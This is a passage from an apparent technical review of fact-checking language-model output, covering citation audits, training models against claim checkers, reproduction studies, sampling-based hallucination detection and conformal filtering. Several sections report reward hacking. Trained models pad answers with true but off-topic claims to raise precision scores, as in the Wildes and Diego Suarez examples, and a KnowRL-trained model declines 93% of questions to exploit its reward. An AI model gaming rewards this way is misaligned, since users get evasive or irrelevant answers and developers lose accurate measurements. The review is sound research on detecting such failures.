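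These rates don't conflict with the audits. OpenAI's grader checks whether a claim is correct according to anything it can find on the web, while Onweller and colleagues check whether the cited page supports it. A model can state a true fact and cite a page that doesn't support it. GPT-5.2 could therefore have a very low rate of false claims even though 41% of its citations failed the support test. The two studies also used different questions.

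### Uncited claims and errors in the source

An audit that checks only citations does not measure the accuracy of uncited sentences. If five of a report's 40 sentences carry one sound citation each and the rest carry none, its citation precision is 100% and its citation recall is 12.5%. Recall counts the other 35 sentences as failures even if they are all true, and neither measure shows how many of them are false. To find out, an auditor has to search for evidence beyond what the report cites, as FActScore and SAFE do.

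Citation audits also don't check whether the source itself is true. Liu and colleagues stress that they measured whether readers can verify a statement, not whether it is true. A report that accurately repeats a planted web document would pass, as would Google's advice to eat rocks. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for what the reader intends to do. An old study of a different group of patients may fully support a sentence but still be a poor basis for treatment. Answering the third question requires details of the source, such as its date, study design and population.

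### Particular systems, particular questions

Audit figures for the same product can differ widely. For Gemini's research agent, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that 54% of relevant statements lacked support, Zhan and colleagues found that 22% of claims were fabricated or misattributed, and Singha Roy and colleagues found that 93% of the main conclusions on one question set were materially smoothed. The studies used different questions, units and versions of the product, so these figures can't be used to tell whether it improved or got worse. A ranking within one study is more informative because every system had the same questions and judge, but it may not hold for other kinds of questions.

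The figures also go out of date quickly. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reported in April 2026 on tests from February 2025, which used prompts designed to push chatbots toward misinformation. The study of citations published in May 2026 tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and by October the study of smoothing was testing Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both did worse on support than their predecessors, so nobody can tell whether a newer version still has the problem without repeating the test.

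## Training models to score well on claim checks

Developers can use a checker to help prevent unsupported claims as well as to find them in finished answers. The checker can score thousands of answers without a human judge, and developers can use the scores to train the model. But training pushes the model toward whatever raises its score, whether or not its answers improve.

### Ranking a model's own answers

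The simplest method uses the score to choose between two answers. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, had a small Llama model write ten biographies of each of 296 people and scored them with FActScore. Ten biographies form 45 pairs, and in each pair the one with the higher score became the "preferred" answer. They then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. For a preferred answer *y*<sub>w</sub> and a rejected answer *y*<sub>l</sub>, the model minimizes

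−log σ(β log[π(*y*<sub>w</sub>)/π<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub>)] − β log[π(*y*<sub>l</sub>)/π<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub>)]),

where π is the probability that the model gives an answer, π<sub>0</sub> is that probability before this training, σ is the logistic function and β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point.

This method, FactTune, raised the number of correct claims in Llama 2's biographies from 12.2 to 17.1 and cut incorrect ones from 5.2 to 2.0. People hired to check a Llama 1 version confirmed most of the improvement. They found that accuracy on biographies rose by 26 points, close to the 25 measured by FActScore. On medical questions they found a rise of 18 points, while FActScore overstated the gain at 27. GPT-4 rated the trained model's text as less conversational for 31 of 40 questions, and some biographies no longer followed the order of events.

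Training a model on text more accurate than it can write unaided can make it less accurate. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that giving a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 retrieved passages raised the FActScore of its biographies from 39.1 to 55.4. They then trained the model with these biographies as the preferred answers and its unaided ones as the rejected answers. Without the passages, the trained model scored only 23.5. They attribute the drop to facts in the preferred biographies that the model had never learned, which taught it to state things it did not know.

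FLAME therefore trains on the model's own answers when an instruction asks for facts, and on human-written answers otherwise. It then combines pairs ranked by precision with ordinary pairs ranked by helpfulness. The table shows the results for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers to those of the model with ordinary training.

| Training | FActScore | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Win rate |
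|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
| The same, then helpfulness pairs (ordinary training) | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50.0% |
| The same, then precision pairs only | 47.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| FLAME, first stage | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 29.1% |
| FLAME, both stages | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |

Helpfulness training added about eight incorrect claims per biography because it favors long, detailed answers. The full FLAME method scored 5.6 points higher than ordinary training but 1.6 points lower than FLAME's first stage alone. The precision pairs therefore limited the damage from helpfulness training but did not reverse it.

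*FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) also labels single sentences, which it can do because its training method needs only a "good" or "bad" label instead of a pair. A sentence is good if all its claims are supported, and a whole answer is good if its F1@100 exceeds 0.75. After three rounds of writing, labelling and training, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's F1@100 rose from 61.7 to 86.5. Precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%, while the number of claims per answer doubled from 67 to 135. At the old precision, an answer long enough for full recall would score 87, so the extra length alone could account for the gain. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model improved more evenly. Its precision rose from 71.9% to 78.5%, and its answers contained 9% more claims.

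Gains on one kind of text may not carry over to others. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) found that training Llama 3 on biographies improved the biographies it wrote under nearly every preference method, but nearly all the methods did poorly on other kinds of questions.

### A reward that counts supported claims

Preference pairs usually come from answers that the model wrote before training, which become less typical of its writing as it changes. In online reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers and receives a reward for each one. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) sampled four answers per question from Llama 3.1 8B and trained it to make answers with above-average rewards more likely. They counted claims with VeriScore, running its steps in parallel so that processing an answer took less than five seconds.

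For an answer with *T* claims, of which *S* are supported, the reward is

*R* = *S*/(1 + *T*) + λ log(1 + *S*) + μ*W*,

where *W* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the untrained model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The three terms are meant to reward precision, detail and relevance. The 1 in the first denominator avoids division by zero, but it also discourages very short answers. A single true claim earns 0.50, while 20 true claims earn 0.95.

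The first two terms do not depend on the question. Adding a claim raises the first term on average if the chance that the claim is supported exceeds *S*/(1 + *T*). A model that knows little about a subject can therefore raise its reward by writing about something else. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

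The table applies the weights of the main model (λ = 0, μ = 0.1) to three invented answers. It assumes that the judge prefers only the first to the untrained model's answer.

| Answer | Precision term | Relevance term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 claims about Wildes, 6 supported | 6/11 = 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| The same, plus 10 true claims about immigration law | 16/21 = 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 20 true claims about immigration law | 20/21 = 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |

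The judge can add at most 0.1, which is too little to make up for the difference in precision. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained models with different combinations of terms and averaged the results over six sets of questions. For these results, they used GPT-4o to judge the win rate against the untrained model.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
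| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (main model) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model trained for precision and detail would probably look best on claim counts alone, with the highest precision and 63% more supported claims than the untrained model, but it has the lowest win rate. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues read its answers and found general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. The relevance term largely fixed this despite its small weight, perhaps because four answers to the same question often have similar precision, so the judge's preference determines which one gets the highest reward.

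The main model gained 23.1 points of precision and made 23% more supported claims. DPO reached almost the same precision (67.8%) but had a win rate of only 37.8%. Because its preference pairs were chosen without regard to relevance, it is fairer to compare DPO with online training that used the precision-only reward, which had a win rate of 43.5%. No human judges checked any of these results.

### Reproducing five methods

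In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction study of five such methods. Three were FLAME, FactAlign and the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, which Amatya's team calls FactGRPO. The other two, KnowRL and FAITH, train on short questions with known answers and reward a model for answering that it does not know. Amatya's team first tried to repeat each method in its original setting and could not fully reproduce any of them.

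| Method | Result | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | FActScore compared with ordinary training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME | Win rate against ordinary training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign | F1@100, retrained 2B model | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| FactAlign | F1@100, released 8B model | +7.3 | +2.7 |
| KnowRL | Accuracy on attempted questions, released model | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO | Precision on biographies | +21.2 | +1.1 |
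| FactGRPO | Supported claims per biography | +4.5 | −1.2 |
| FAITH | Precision, without its final retrieval stage | +1.2 | +0.3 |

Some of these failures are weak evidence against the original methods. The FactAlign retraining left out the general preference data, and Huang and Chen had also found no gain without it. The FactGRPO run lasted 400 steps instead of about 3,700, and it trained a small add-on to the model (an adapter) instead of all the model's weights. Amatya and colleagues accept that this run covered only a tenth of the published training.

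KnowRL's result reproduced, but it is misleading. The released model declined 93% of the questions, compared with 10% for its base model, and its correct answers fell from nine to two out of 500. Accuracy rose only because the measure leaves out declined questions. KnowRL's correctness term gives 2 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the model is right with probability *p*, attempting an answer earns 3*p* − 1 on average, so declining scores higher whenever *p* is below two thirds. Several training runs ended with the model declining almost every question.

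Amatya and colleagues then used all five methods to train Llama 3.1 8B with adapters and gave the resulting models the same tests. These are the results for biographies, with precision and F1 in percent. The last two columns give credit only for supported claims that a language model judged relevant.

| Model | Claims per answer | Precision | Precision, relevant only | F1@20, relevant only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
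| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1 | 28.3 | 32.5 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8 | 29.4 | 32.4 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3 | 28.4 | 32.6 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1 | 23.7 | 29.1 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 34.2 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 3.6 |

No method was substantially better than the untrained model. Only two gains were statistically significant. One was FAITH's gain in precision on relevant claims, which came from biographies averaging three words. The other was FactGRPO's gain of 1.7 points in F1, which is no longer significant if *K* is 23 instead of 20. No method improved significantly on short questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, FactGRPO lost about 18 points of accuracy and FAITH lost about 25.

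### How much the reproduction settles

The common test used one fairly small model and trained each method once. It was also unfair to FLAME, which Lin and colleagues had designed to avoid training a model on facts it might not know, because the training answers came from Llama 2 70B and from people. The result is good evidence that these methods do not work reliably in a small-scale setup, but weak evidence about full training.

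The best evidence on a larger model comes from Amatya and colleagues, who reproduced FLAME at its original size of 70 billion parameters and trained all the weights. FLAME again scored higher than ordinary training on FActScore (54.2 against 51.6) and again slightly lower than its own first stage (54.6), so the pattern of limited damage held up. Their results did not support the claim that FLAME preserves helpfulness, although they had to replace the unreleased reward models and use a newer judge. Apart from FLAME, the published training experiments behind the five methods used models of at most 8 billion parameters.

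Amatya and colleagues also conclude that the FactGRPO model exploited its reward, and they show convincingly that the reward can be exploited. One answer about the garden designer Diego Suarez contained an admission of having no information about him and a description of what garden designers do, and it scored 0.93 out of 1 for precision. On average, answers with more irrelevant claims received higher rewards.

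It is less clear whether training caused the irrelevant claims. About two fifths of the long answers contained at least one such claim, whichever method produced them, and FactGRPO's share for biographies (36%) was at the bottom of the range. FactGRPO's average reward also hardly rose in 400 steps, from 0.704 to 0.718, so it had not learned to exploit the reward much. The falling win rates in the original experiment are stronger evidence. Online and offline training may have performed alike only because neither changed the model much, since the final training stage moved precision and F1 on long answers by less than three points for every method.

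### What the reproduction found about the score

When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for every model that wrote long answers. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported. FactGRPO and FLAME also moved from below the untrained model to above it in the ranking. Verifier error probably explains some of the drop, because the search used extracts of only 25 words. Of the rejected claims on which two human annotators agreed, they found that Wikipedia supported 22%.

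Two members of the research team independently labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic verdicts. They agreed with each other on 78% of the verdicts on web evidence. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If these rates held for all claims, a text with a measured precision of 40% would actually have about 60% of its claims supported by the evidence (0.40 × 0.97 + 0.60 × 0.35).

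VeriScore's scores are too low when it wrongly rejects true claims. Using these scores as a reward could also change what a model writes. The model would lose reward for the rejected claims, and if these are mostly obscure details, it would learn to replace them with widely repeated facts. The audit did not test this.

The relevance filter was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the true share of irrelevant claims is lower than the share it removed. The list of claims was also unstable, as two runs of VeriScore on the same answer produced identical lists less than half the time.

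### All-or-nothing rewards

One way to keep a model from gaining reward by padding its answers with true claims is to reward only answers without errors. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) give an answer a reward of 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The verifier reads the whole answer without splitting it into claims, which made training two to four times as fast as with VeriScore.

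The table shows their results for Qwen3 8B. The error rate is the share of claims in long answers that a separate claim check found unsupported. The quality score comes from AlpacaEval, which compares responses to general instructions.

| Training | Error rate | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 53.0 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 53.9 |

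The trained model's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so most of the claims it dropped were wrong. It declined to answer 55% of short questions about little-known subjects, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%. When told to guess, it did as well as before training, so it had not forgotten the answers.

A model can exploit this reward too, by saying less. Each uncertain claim it adds lowers the chance that the whole answer is free of errors, so an empty answer is the safest. A penalty for moving away from the original model prevents this, but Chen, Asai and colleagues found that when the penalty was too weak, the model wrote brief, uninformative answers. The model can also invent details that no document mentions without lowering its reward, because the verifier checks only for contradictions.

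The large quality loss with the VeriScore reward resembles what Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw without their relevance term, so adding that term might have improved the result. A yes-or-no reward is not enough by itself to preserve quality, which still fell when the researchers turned VeriScore into one by setting a threshold of 0.5. The five reproduced methods did not include the all-or-nothing reward.

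Other designs change which claims count. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a model for covering a checklist of facts prepared for each question, so true but irrelevant claims add nothing to that part of the reward. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a medical model, groups claims that mean the same thing and checks one from each group, so repeated claims count only once, as in Core. It also gives more weight to the claims closest to the content of the answer.

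### Why a score can agree with people and still fail in training

Comparing a checker's verdicts with those of human judges shows how often the checker is right on text that nobody has optimized to score well. Training changes the text a model writes, so a kind of answer too rare to affect the comparison can become common if it earns a high reward.

The size of this effect follows from the usual training objective, which is the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. At the optimum, the odds of one answer over another are their original odds multiplied by *e*<sup>Δ/β</sup>, where Δ is the difference in reward. Suppose a model initially changes the subject in 1% of its answers, and doing so raises the reward by 0.3, as in the Wildes example. With β = 0.1, the odds rise 20-fold and the share of such answers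 rises to 17%. With β = 0.05, the share rises to 80%. Only about three of 300 validation answers from the original model would have changed the subject. Chen, Asai and colleagues used β values of 0.001 and 0.003, which would permit a far larger shift, although training normally stops well before the optimum.

Verifier errors can grow in the same way. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) graded answers against lists of criteria instead of checking claims. Its weak verifier agreed with a panel of stronger models on 76–82% of judgments. When that verifier supplied the reward, the scores it gave rose sharply during training, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. A verifier with 92% agreement narrowed the gap but did not close it.

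A better verifier would not have helped with Diego Suarez, however. Garden designers do consider the climate and the soil, so a human judge asked about those claims one at a time would have accepted them too. Researchers therefore have to repeat the comparison with human judges on the trained model's answers, as Tian and colleagues did, and ask the judges whether each answer addresses the question as well as whether its claims are true.

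## Claims that no available source can settle

The methods described so far depend on finding a text that settles the claim. Sometimes there is none, for one of several reasons:

- **Nobody has published the fact.** An answer might state how many people attended a company's last board meeting. The minutes may record the number, but a search engine cannot reach them.
- **The fact is too recent.** A copy of Wikipedia made in 2018 contains no results for an election held in 2019.
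- **The claim reports a new research result.** When a paper gives a figure from its own experiment, the only evidence may be the files that the experiment produced.
- **The claim is negative.** "Nobody has tested this" is rarely written down anywhere, even when it is true.
- **Experts disagree.** They may read the same evidence and still differ on whether pineapple juice is "good for sinus issues".

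A newer copy of the source can settle a claim about events that the old copy predates, and access to private records can settle a claim about a board meeting. But more documents may not help when experts disagree about what the evidence means.

### Unsupported, or not enough information?

A checker that finds no evidence about a claim can count the claim against the text, as FActScore and VeriScore do, or give it a separate verdict, such as FEVER's "not enough information" label.

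Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that a claim missing from the retrieved text should not count as an error if it is true. Their method, FRANQ, estimates the chance that a claim is true as

*P*(supported) × *P*(true if supported) + *P*(not supported) × *P*(true if not supported).

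To estimate the chance that an unsupported claim is true, FRANQ removes the retrieved passages and measures the probability the model assigns to the claim's wording without them. Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being supported, a 90% chance of being true if it is, and a 70% chance of being true if it isn't. FRANQ gives it a 74% chance of being true (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7), whereas a test of support alone would give it 20%.

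The annotation work for FRANQ also shows how unreliable negative verdicts can be. A version of GPT-4o with web search labeled claims from generated answers. About 90% of its "true" labels were correct, but only about 40% of its "false" and "unverifiable" labels were. The researchers therefore reviewed all the negative labels by hand. They dropped the claims that remained unverifiable, so their results do not show how well FRANQ handles such claims.

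The choice of rule can change a score greatly. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited four AI systems that plan experiments, run them and write up the results. They checked whether each claim matched the sources, code or experiments behind it. For one system, InternAgent-1.5, the first audit covered 111 records, each pairing a claim with one kind of evidence, and found 40 supported, 6 contradicted and 65 unverifiable. After a language model with web access searched for more evidence on the unverifiable records, the totals were 86 supported, 16 contradicted and 9 unverifiable.

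| How to treat unverifiable records | Supported share, first audit | Supported share, after further search |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as unsupported | 36% | 77% |
| Leave them out | 87% | 84% |
| Report the lowest and highest possible share | 36–95% | 77–86% |

Counting unverifiable records as unsupported made the system look far worse than it did after the second search. Excluding them gave a result close to the later one, but only because the records settled in that search were supported about as often as the others. Across all four systems, the second search covered 198 records and found 135 supported and 35 contradicted, leaving 28 unresolved. Wang and colleagues' main measure, the "claim drift rate", combines unverifiable and contradicted claims, and they advise readers to look at the two counts separately.

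Each rule also rewards a different kind of writing. Suppose a model writes an answer with ten supported claims and five refuted ones, then adds 50 claims that nobody can check. If the checker leaves those out, the score stays at 67%, so a model could fill its answers with uncheckable claims without lowering its score. If the checker counts them as unsupported, the score drops to 15%, and a model would learn to avoid anything new or obscure. Reporting the range shows the uncertainty but gives a developer no single number to optimize.

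### Medical claims without a trial

In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how often medical research can settle health claims people make online. Five clinical experts checked claims from Reddit against randomized controlled trials, in which researchers assign patients to treatments by chance. A program supplied ten trial abstracts for each claim. The experts judged which were relevant, then gave a verdict based on all of them.

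In the final round, all five experts checked the same five claims. Twenty of their 25 verdicts were "no relevant abstracts", including all five verdicts on three of the claims. Yet the researchers had already used a program to remove claims that no trial could verify.

One post asked whether grapefruit changes how two epilepsy drugs work. No trial has examined this, and running one may not be feasible. Joseph and colleagues give four reasons why a trial may be missing:

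- The claim does not name a treatment.
- The trial would be unethical, as it would be if researchers assigned people to smoke.
- The combination of patients, treatment and outcome is too specific for anyone to study in practice.
- The answer would be of little use to medicine.

The study is small. The experts did not search for evidence themselves, so poor retrieval may explain some of the 20 verdicts. The evidence was also restricted to trials. Joseph and colleagues suggest adding other kinds, such as cohort studies and case reports, which might settle some of these claims, though less conclusively.

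The experts agreed little on the overall verdict, with a kappa of 0.12, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Five claims are too few for a stable figure, and kappa tends to be low when most verdicts fall into one category. The experts' discussions better explain why they disagreed. If the person who posted about pineapple juice expected relief within days, the claim is false. One expert might call this a minor inaccuracy because the juice may help slowly, while another might call it a serious falsehood because it could lead someone to skip a better treatment. The experts often accepted each other's explanations even when their labels differed.

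Joseph and colleagues recommend that a system ask what the person means, suggest a related question that the evidence can answer, and decline to give a verdict if there isn't one. A checker that scores finished text can't ask anyone, but it can report the experts' reasons instead of reducing them to one label.

### "Nobody has tested this"

In one of the papers that Wang and colleagues audited, an AI system claimed that earlier methods for solving certain equations had not separately tested a particular design choice. The first audit found this unverifiable. Human reviewers then checked the abstracts of four related papers and still could not verify it, because an abstract may leave out a test that was run.

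A single counterexample refutes a negative claim, but confirming it requires a search that would have found a counterexample if there were one. Let *p* be the chance, before searching, that somebody has run the test, and *d* the chance that the search finds it if so. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that the test exists is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*].

Suppose a negative claim has a 50% chance of being false before the search. A search that covers only abstracts, which often omit the relevant details, might have a 30% chance of finding a counterexample if one exists. Finding nothing then lowers the chance that the claim is false only to 41%. If the search covers full papers and has an 80% chance of finding a counterexample, the chance falls to 17%. An empty search is therefore some evidence for a negative claim, but a checker can use it only with an estimate of how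 often the search misses counterexamples.

### Agreement among repeated samples

When no source is available, a checker can ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, reasoned that a model will repeat facts it has learned but invent different details each time it guesses.

They had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people, and annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. For each passage, the method has three steps:

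1. The model writes 20 more passages from the same prompt, with a setting that makes its word choices vary.
2. A language model compares each sentence of the original with each new passage and answers whether the passage supports the sentence. "Yes" scores 0, "no" scores 1, and any other reply scores 0.5.
3. The average is the sentence's inconsistency score. If 15 of the 20 passages fail to support a sentence, it scores 0.75.

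The researchers ranked sentences by this score and measured the average precision of the ranking. A random ranking would score 73 for finding sentences with errors and 27 for finding accurate ones. SelfCheckGPT scored 93 and 67. Rankings based on the probabilities GPT-3 had assigned to its own words scored at most 88 and 54. SelfCheckGPT's scores, averaged over whole passages, had a correlation of 0.78 with human judgments. The correlation fell only to 0.76 with four samples instead of 20.

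Manakul and colleagues also replaced the 20 samples with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. The correlation rose from 0.78 to 0.86. The score for finding completely wrong sentences in passages that were not entirely invented rose from 53 to 65. One paragraph from a real source was therefore more useful than 20 samples from the model, especially in passages that mixed true and false sentences.

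### Semantic entropy

Two answers can use different words for the same fact, so a checker has to compare meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers to a question and put two answers in the same group if each entails the other. If *p*<sub>c</sub> is the share of answers in group *c*, the semantic entropy is

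−Σ<sub>c</sub> *p*<sub>c</sub> ln *p*<sub>c</sub>.

Semantic entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread over more meanings. One version counts the answers, and another weights them by the probability the model assigns to each. The two perform about equally well.

For example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes gave the correct variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. Five answers of each kind would give an entropy of 0.69. However, the method can make mistakes when it groups answers by meaning. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

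Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. It had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed from the exact wording. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

For longer texts, the method splits the answer into claims and has a model write questions that each claim would answer. The original model then answers each question three more times, and the program computes the entropy of these answers together with the claim. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this worked better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

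### When nine of ten samples repeat an error

Suppose a town library opened in 1926, but a widely copied web page gives the year as 1962. A model trained on those copies is asked for the opening year ten times, and it answers "1962" nine times and "1926" once.

SelfCheckGPT would give the false claim an inconsistency score of 0.1, because one sample in ten fails to support it. The true claim would score 0.9. The semantic entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.33, compared with 2.30 if all ten answers had differed. Both methods would therefore rate the wrong year as reliable. Taking 100 samples would only measure more precisely how often the model outputs "1962".

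Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors from the scope of their method. It is meant to detect "confabulations", wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next, and they state that it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong.

Agreement between samples is stronger evidence for a claim when fewer false claims show the same agreement. Suppose 80% of a model's claims are true, and 70% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones appear in at least nine of ten samples. Then 93% of the claims that appear that often are true. On a subject full of copied mistakes, 70% of the false claims might also appear that often. Agreement would then provide no information, and the figure would stay at 80%.

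### Self-questioning and probes

In Chain-of-Verification, a model drafts an answer, writes questions to test the facts in it, answers them separately, and revises the draft. Answering the questions separately keeps the model from simply repeating the draft. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* includes the method among ways to reduce invented claims in medicine. The method can correct a slip made while writing a long answer, but it would not correct the library's opening year, because the model would probably answer "1962" again. Revising answers from memory had similarly mixed results in the FactCorrector experiments described earlier.

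A probe examines a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. Farquhar and colleagues trained a logistic regression on final-layer activations to predict whether the model had answered correctly, using 400 questions with known answers from each collection. The probe's average AUROC was 0.69, well below semantic entropy's, and it did worse on types of questions it hadn't been trained on.

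A probe could in principle catch an error that the model repeats every time, if the model's activations differ from those it produces when giving a true answer. The probe would have to learn that difference from labelled examples and would need access to the model's internals, which many commercial providers do not offer.

### Comparing the methods on atomic claims

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, published a comparison of these methods in February 2026. Five models wrote 500 biographies each and answered 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For every prompt, each model wrote one original answer and ten more samples. The researchers tested three main ways of scoring an atomic claim:

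- **Entailment** is the average probability, according to a second model, that a sample entails the claim.
- **Graph scores** pool the claims from all the samples and link each claim to every sample that entails it. A claim scores well if it has a central place in this network.
- **Questions** work as in the long-text version of semantic entropy, by turning the claim into a question and checking whether the model's answers agree.

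The table gives the AUROC of the best variant of each method, averaged over the five models.

| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Graph scores | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Questions | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Entailment, whole sentences instead of claims | 0.69 | 0.62 |

Entailment is the best choice because it matches the graph method's scores with less computation. With ten samples, checking an answer with 25 claims takes 250 comparisons using entailment and about 750 using the graph method, which also has to split every sample into claims. Using more than five samples barely improved entailment's results.

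The question method did poorly because atomic claims are hard to turn into good questions. For "Katherine Ryan was an actor", the obvious question is what Ryan's profession was. Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so the model can give several different correct answers, and the method counts this variety as uncertainty. Asking "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this problem but gives the answer away. Farquhar and colleagues used larger units that combined several facts, which may explain their better results.

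Bouchard and colleagues also used the scores to remove doubtful claims. Removing the lower-scoring half from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%, but for every 100 original claims, this removed about 27 true ones along with 23 false ones.

The labels in this comparison came from checking claims against Wikipedia, so a true claim missing from the relevant article counts as an error. The tests of SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy also used claims or questions with known answers. None of these studies measured how well the methods work on claims that no source can settle. The methods could do worse on such claims, since the model may have had little or nothing to learn from.

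### Conformal filtering

A score such as 0.8 does not tell a reader how likely a claim is to be true. Conformal filtering, which Mohri and Hashimoto proposed for language models in 2024, uses labelled examples to choose a cutoff that comes with a statistical guarantee. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied it to systems that search in several rounds before answering. The method works as follows:

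1. Split each of *n* calibration answers into claims, score every claim, and label it as supported or not.
2. For each answer, find the lowest cutoff that removes every unsupported claim. If the claims score 0.9 (supported), 0.7 (unsupported) and 0.5 (supported), the cutoff has to be just above 0.7, which also removes the supported claim at 0.5.
3. Sort these cutoffs from lowest to highest. For an allowed error rate α, take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
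4. In new answers, keep only the claims that reach this cutoff.

On average over calibration sets and new answers, at least a fraction 1 − α of filtered answers are guaranteed to contain no unsupported claim. This guarantee applies to whole answers and does not establish that any particular claim is true. An answer counts as a success even if filtering removes all its claims.

Rehman and Yeh tested two models on three sets of 60 questions, splitting each set 100 different ways into 30 questions for calibration and 30 for testing. With a target of 95%, 95.8–97.2% of the filtered answers had no unsupported claims, compared with 56–76% before filtering. But the filter kept only 4–31% of the claims, and only 10–51% of the answers had anything left.

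These figures imply that the guarantee can be misleading for the answers a user actually sees. In the worst case, 9.7% of answers still contained claims. The overall failure rate was at least 2.8%, and an empty answer cannot fail, so at least 29% of the answers with claims contained an unsupported one.

The filter removed so much partly because the calibration set was small. With 30 examples and a target of 95%, the position in step 3 is 31 × 0.95 = 29.45, which rounds up to 30, so the cutoff is the strictest that any calibration answer needed. The score was also weak. It measured how closely a retrieved document resembled the question and the claim, so a false claim on the right topic could score almost as high as a true one.

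Labels are needed because the score alone doesn't show where errors become rare. In this study a language model supplied them, so the guarantee is only as good as that model's judgments. The new cases must also be exchangeable with the calibration cases, which roughly means they come from the same mix. Suppose a developer calibrates on biographies of famous people, where 5% of answers contain an unsupported claim above the cutoff. For little-known people the share might be 30%. Only 70% of the filtered answers would then be free of unsupported claims, instead of the guaranteed 95%, and the developer couldn't tell from the output.

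Claims without a source are a serious obstacle to calibration because a developer cannot label them. The calibration examples therefore have to be claims that a source can settle, and these may differ from claims without a source in ways that make the calibration unreliable for the latter.

### Tracing numbers to experiment logs

No reference work contains a new research result, but the experiment usually leaves files behind. In *Beyond fabrication* (October 2026), Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues traced numbers in papers written by AI agents to the result files the agents had saved. The papers came from a public test in which a language model had judged that only 21 of 135 submissions met its standards of research integrity.

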